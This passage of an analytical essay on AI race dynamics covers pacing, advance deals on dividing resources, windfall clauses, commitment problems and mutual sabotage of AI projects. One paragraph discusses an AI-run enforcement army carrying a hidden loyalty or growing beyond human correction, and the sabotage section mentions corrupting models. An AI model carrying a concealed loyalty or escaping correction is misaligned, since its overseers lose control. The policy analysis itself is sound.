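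Lifland wants the United States to pause anyway, as soon as possible, and to use the pause to show China that it is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. This is a conditional pause in which one side goes first. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's example makes a similar choice when it slows down while its rival catches up, then races again if the rival doesn't slow down too. Whether pausing first is wise depends on the size of the lead and how likely the rival is to respond. In the example, increasing the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the confidence the leader needed from 17% to 48%.

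Anthropic's delay had no such condition. The company didn't say what it would do if rivals slowed down or sped up, so they had little reason to respond. The delay could still have shown them that Anthropic was willing to accept a loss. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company would want two conditions met for a wider pause. All the leading labs would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. None of the steps taken in 2026 met both conditions.

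### Whether pacing protects the companies in front

Some critics think the companies calling for restraint mainly want to protect their position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. According to the analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic's emphasis on safety reinforces its market position. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call was genuine.

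In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing makes both firms richer. At a hazard of 0.8, each gets 0.4 instead of 0.357. But restraint that no government enforces has to be profitable to last, so the fact that companies would profit from it is weak evidence that they have invented the danger.

But the leader in the model gives up its lead by waiting at the threshold while its rival catches up, rather than profiting by holding the rival back. This suggests judging real proposals by how they affect the leader's advantage. A limit that applies only to the most capable models lets smaller companies close the gap. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the gap, and expensive tests required of every developer could widen it. Amodei's waiting period is of the first kind, since it covers only models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

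Letting smaller companies catch up has a drawback that a two-firm model can't capture. Each additional company at the threshold could break away, and all the others would have to watch it.

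## Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Pacing slows a race, but somebody may still win it and take nearly everything. A and B could instead agree beforehand how to divide the resources. They would lock in who owns what early, but leave open what each does with its share. Fin Moorhouse argues for such deals in the Forethought essay cited in the first section for its example of the United States and China.

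Moorhouse accepts that actors should usually put off decisions with very long-lasting effects. The exception is a deal that both sides want only because neither knows how things will turn out. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but afterwards it is too late.

### Why waiting shrinks the gains

Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance of taking all the resources, and each values a fraction of them at the square root of that fraction, so a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. The gamble is worth 0.5 to each actor and an even split is worth 0.71, so both should sign a deal to split the resources. Once A knows it has won, signing would cut its payoff from 1 to 0.71, so it will refuse.

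If A's chance of winning is p, the gamble is worth p to A, and A will accept any guaranteed share of at least p². B will accept any share of at least (1 − p)². They can bargain over the rest.

| A's chance of winning | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

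Suppose the odds are even today, but next year's news will make one side a 90% favourite. If A and B wait for the news and then share the gains equally, the favourite will get 90% of the resources and the other side 10%. That prospect is worth 0.63 to each today, less than the 0.71 from signing now. Moorhouse shows that if both sides agree on the odds, news can only shrink the gains from a deal on average. They should therefore sign as early as possible, even if one is already ahead.

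Moorhouse assumes that each extra unit of resources loses value faster than the square root implies, because each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, which leaves 98% of the total to bargain over. That share falls to 9% if one side is 99% likely to win.

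Overconfidence can prevent a deal. If A and B each think they are 80% likely to win, and each values resources at the square root of the amount, each will demand at least 64% of the total, so no split can satisfy both. On Moorhouse's assumption, each would still settle for 16%.

If an actor values every unit of resources equally, a guaranteed half is worth no more to it than an even chance of getting everything. It therefore gains from an even split only by avoiding the waste of a race, though that gain can still be large. In the preemption race with a leader's share of 80%, haste left each actor with 0.2, while an even split would give each 0.5 and remove the reason to hurry.

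The right assumption depends on what the actors want. A ruler who wants luxury has little use for a second galaxy, but someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible values the last galaxy as much as the first. An actor that hasn't finished deliberating may not know which kind of goal it has.

### Bets on the size of the prize and on ethics

Moorhouse describes two other deals, mainly between individuals, that depend on shared ignorance. In one, neither party knows how much there will be to own. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if resources are plentiful and 10 if they are scarce, with equal probability. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob cares much more about avoiding the bad outcome. Bob could promise Annie 30 units if resources are plentiful, in return for 8 if they are scarce. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. The value of Bob's prospects to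 him rises from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to 35.5.

The other deal is a bet on ethics. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that resources can do 100 times as much good, as one ethical theory implies. Ben values resources the same whether or not the theory is true. Each will have 50 units of resources. Ben could promise Ava all 50 of his if the theory turns out to be true, in return for 6 of hers if it doesn't. This nearly doubles the good Ava can expect to do and leaves Ben slightly better off. Two equal powers could gain little more than this, because neither can buy more than the other has.

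To settle the bet, somebody has to decide whether the theory is true. Moorhouse suggests that Ava and Ben agree now on which future AI model to ask, how to word the question and when to ask it, and that they cancel the bet if the model can't give an answer. For A and B, this would make a share of the resources depend on deliberation that hasn't happened yet. It would also give each of them a reason to influence the model that settles the bet.

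Law is another obstacle if governments hand out rights to space for free. People would then have to stake wealth they don't yet own, and common-law courts generally won't enforce a transfer of income from a contract that doesn't yet exist. If governments auction the rights instead, people can stake money they already have, and twice the money buys twice as many stars.

### Signing before they are wise

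All these deals require people to make enormous decisions before they have thought them through. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, unfamiliar with shares and struggling with hyperinflation, quickly sold theirs for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. People who don't yet understand what a star is worth could likewise sell one for too little, and might never be able to earn the wealth back.

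Moorhouse suggests several safeguards:

- Only people who pass a test of understanding could sign.
- Nobody could stake more than, say, 10% of their future resources.
- A judge or an agreed AI model could cancel a deal that was foolish given what people knew when they made it.
- A deal could cover ownership and leave use open, or forbid harmful uses such as building weapons.

A deal between great powers could also expire. The signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because they didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if A and B know they will renegotiate in 20 years, each may race to be stronger by then.

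The safeguards that protect people from their own mistakes can also help a winner escape the deal. A court can hold a homeowner who merely regrets buying insurance to the contract, but B has no court to appeal to if A wins and then declares that the original split was a mistake. The cap and the limit to ownership are safer for B in this respect because A and B settle both when they sign.

Moorhouse argues that these deals help everyone who signs and hurt nobody else. This is doubtful for a deal between two powers to divide everything, since most of humanity would have no part in it. But if the alternative is that one power takes everything, outsiders may be better off with two, because they could compare the two systems and perhaps move between them. Moorhouse considers power-sharing the most promising of the three kinds of deal but also the hardest to achieve, and is unsure whether it is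 possible.

### Why the stronger side may break its promise

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the essay, objected that powerful parties have often broken their deals. Political scientists have studied this problem as a cause of war. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a division that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why rational states sometimes fight anyway. The first is that each side has secrets about its strength and an incentive to exaggerate it. The second is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would accept a bargain but at least one can't be trusted to keep it.

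Suppose A and B would each win a fight today with probability 0.5, but A's chance will soon fall to 0.2. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If A fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If A waits, B can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so B won't accept a deal that gives it less. That would leave A with at most 0.3, so A fights now.

A and B can each expect 0.4 from a fight today. Both would do better if B could guarantee A a later share of 0.45 and keep 0.55 for itself. But once B is stronger, it can get 0.7 by breaking the promise. Offering A something immediately helps little if most of what they are dividing lies in the future.

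Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and the shift is larger than what a fight would waste. Here the shift is 0.3 and the waste is 0.2. If A's chance were to fall only to 0.35, B could credibly promise A as much as 0.45, and peace would be possible.

Powell finds the same mechanism when attacking first is an advantage, because a side that bargains gives its rival the chance to strike. If a fight would destroy 20% of the prize, and striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, no division of the prize would be better for both sides than attacking.

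AI could cause an unusually large shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates that if only one country develops superintelligence, it is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive advantage over all others. Nobody could then punish it for breaking a treaty. Its rivals would much prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits to a nuclear war. Without that guarantee, they may have a rational case for attacking first.

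Even if A and B sign at the right time, they need a way to hold the eventual winner to the deal or to prevent either from becoming strong enough to ignore it.

### Promises to share the windfall

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest that AI companies could promise to give money to good causes if their annual profits exceed a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. The promise has a low expected cost when made early because such profits are unlikely. The losing companies would not receive the money, but a company may still prefer this to a rival keeping everything.

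*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise to donate part of the prize to Armstrong and colleagues' race. Suppose the leader is 0.25 ahead in capability, enmity is 0.5, and each company values a donated dollar at 80% of one it keeps. Without the promise, the leader chooses a safety level of 50%. If both companies promise to donate 56% of the prize, the laggard has less reason to overtake, so the leader can choose full safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89, and the laggard's from 0.25 to 0.67.

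The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so nobody would be bound alone. Bova and colleagues argue that the promise is credible because a company that learns it is ahead would usually still prefer to have the clause. But the leader has this preference only while the danger remains. Once it has won safely, it gets 0.89 by keeping its promise and 1 by breaking it. They acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

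Ordinary contract law may be too weak to enforce the deal, even against a winner that obeys the courts. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that the usual damages for breach of contract would probably not make up for the missing donations, which could leave the clause practically unenforceable in England.

A company can also abandon its promise before it wins. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns, which served a similar purpose. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that the company ended this "capped-profit" model when it restructured in October 2025. OpenAI needed money before it had any windfall to share. Half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank had depended on the restructuring and the end of the cap, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*.

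The public kept part of what it was promised. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had resisted an earlier plan to eliminate OpenAI's nonprofit, which stayed in control. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion. A government can therefore protect part of such a promise when a company makes it. Rival governments have no higher authority to enforce their promises to each other, and in Tan's example they would have to promise the loser about 48%.

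### An enforcer that neither side controls

A and B could build their own enforcer. Moorhouse imagines the United States and China jointly creating a military force strong enough to punish either of them, run by AI systems bound to uphold the deal. A and B could also merge the work that would make one side dominant, as Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2025 for the development of frontier AI. European countries merged their trade policies, and many also adopted a shared currency, partly to make war between them less likely.

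Both sides would fight over control of a human-run world army. Moorhouse thinks an AI-run army could avoid this, because the two sides could design the AI's motives together and check them. This depends on checking that an AI keeps its goal, a doubtful step that lasting lock-in also requires. If engineers from one side could hide a loyalty in the system while building it, they could break the deal before it began. Once the army is stronger than both sides, the main danger is the AI itself, which neither A nor B could correct.

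Each side could instead install a machine at home that would damage its own country if its government broke the deal. This needs no shared army, but B would have to know what A's machine does. Even if B inspected it at signing, A could alter it later.

A and B gain most by signing early, but that is also when machines like these are least tested. They might have to sign first and rely on a cruder way to enforce the deal until the machine is ready.

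### Inspections and balanced growth

A and B might not need an enforcer if they grew in step and each could punish small breaches by the other. According to Moorhouse, each side must be able to observe the other's strength, no single breach can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future. The American and Soviet arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections for this observation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also restricted defences, so that each country remained vulnerable to the other and had less to gain from cheating.

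Powell's condition suggests how good the monitoring has to be. A side that gets ahead in secret can break the deal once its rival can no longer respond in time. In the earlier example, A must therefore be able to find out and respond before B improves its odds by more than 20 percentage points. If a secret project improved B's odds by 5 points a month, A would have less than four months to do so. If it improved them by 20 points in a week, monthly inspections would be too infrequent.

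More information doesn't always bring peace. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If inspectors told A that B was about to overtake it permanently, A's best response might be to attack while it still could. Inspections can correct mistaken fears, but if A's fear is accurate, A and B also need a way to stop the shift in power.

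### Trading knowledge for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact between a leader and a laggard that keeps the balance of power steady. The laggard stops its research. In return, whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either breaks the pact, both race from then on. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both avoid the accidents that a second research programme might cause.

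Cash often wouldn't work as well as shared knowledge. If the leader paid the laggard every year, the gap would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would race while it still had a chance. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that stops sharing.

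The pact may work only if the leader is ahead by the right amount. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, because it might win. A leader three or more discoveries ahead prefers not to share, because it will probably win anyway, so the pact works only when the gap is two. When they make losing the race much less harmful, the pact doesn't work at any gap, because the leader is no longer worried enough to share.

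"Deliberate or Rush" also finds that the pact can sometimes survive when one side can't check whether the other is cheating. A laggard may decide that secret research is not worth the expense and the risk of an accident that would reveal it. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can share one at fixed intervals, but a run of bad luck may leave it with nothing to share, and the laggard will think it has cheated.

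The pact resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in nuclear powers within a decade. There are still only nine, although about 40 countries could build the weapons. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some scholars reject this interpretation of the treaty, including Swango, who argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping the countries that joined. Some studies also find that countries receiving civilian help are more likely to pursue a bomb, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

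A more basic limitation for A and B is that the pact ends when the leader makes the decisive discovery and keeps it. The laggard has agreed to lose the race in exchange for benefits along the way. It might accept this if losing meant a smaller economy, but probably not if it meant having almost no say over the future. The pact could give both sides time to deliberate, but they would need a separate guarantee of how that say would be divided in the end.

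### Threatening to sabotage the winner

If neither side trusts the other to share after winning, each can threaten to stop the other from winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes methods ranging from cyberattacks and corrupting the models to destroying data centres. If the threat works, states hold back and nobody has to carry it out.

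A might lose less by responding to the shift it feared earlier with sabotage instead of war. Suppose sabotaging B's project lowers A's payoff by 0.05. If the sabotage works, the odds stay even and A can settle for half the prize, which leaves it with 0.45. If it fails, A has missed its chance to fight and gets at most 0.25. Fighting now is worth 0.4, so sabotage is better only if it is more than 75% likely to work.

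Better defences for AI projects could be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the threat against them would depend on missiles alone. A state could break the arrangement by hiding or hardening its project, and its rival would have to decide whether to attack before the work was finished.

Other critics doubt that states would know when to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether the threats are credible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could miss a decisive advance or sabotage a harmless project by mistake. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that the victim might not know who was responsible and that states might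 not be able to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence was easier in these respects because a missile launch is hard to mistake for routine activity.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so the practical task is to make threats of sabotage stable. This reasonably answers critics who would do without the threats, but it doesn't show that states could identify the right moment to act.

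Even a reliable threat of sabotage only keeps either side from winning. It doesn't settle who gets what, and A and B would have to keep watching each other for as long as either could restart. But the threat could keep their odds close to even, which is when both have the most to gain from signing a deal on who gets what.
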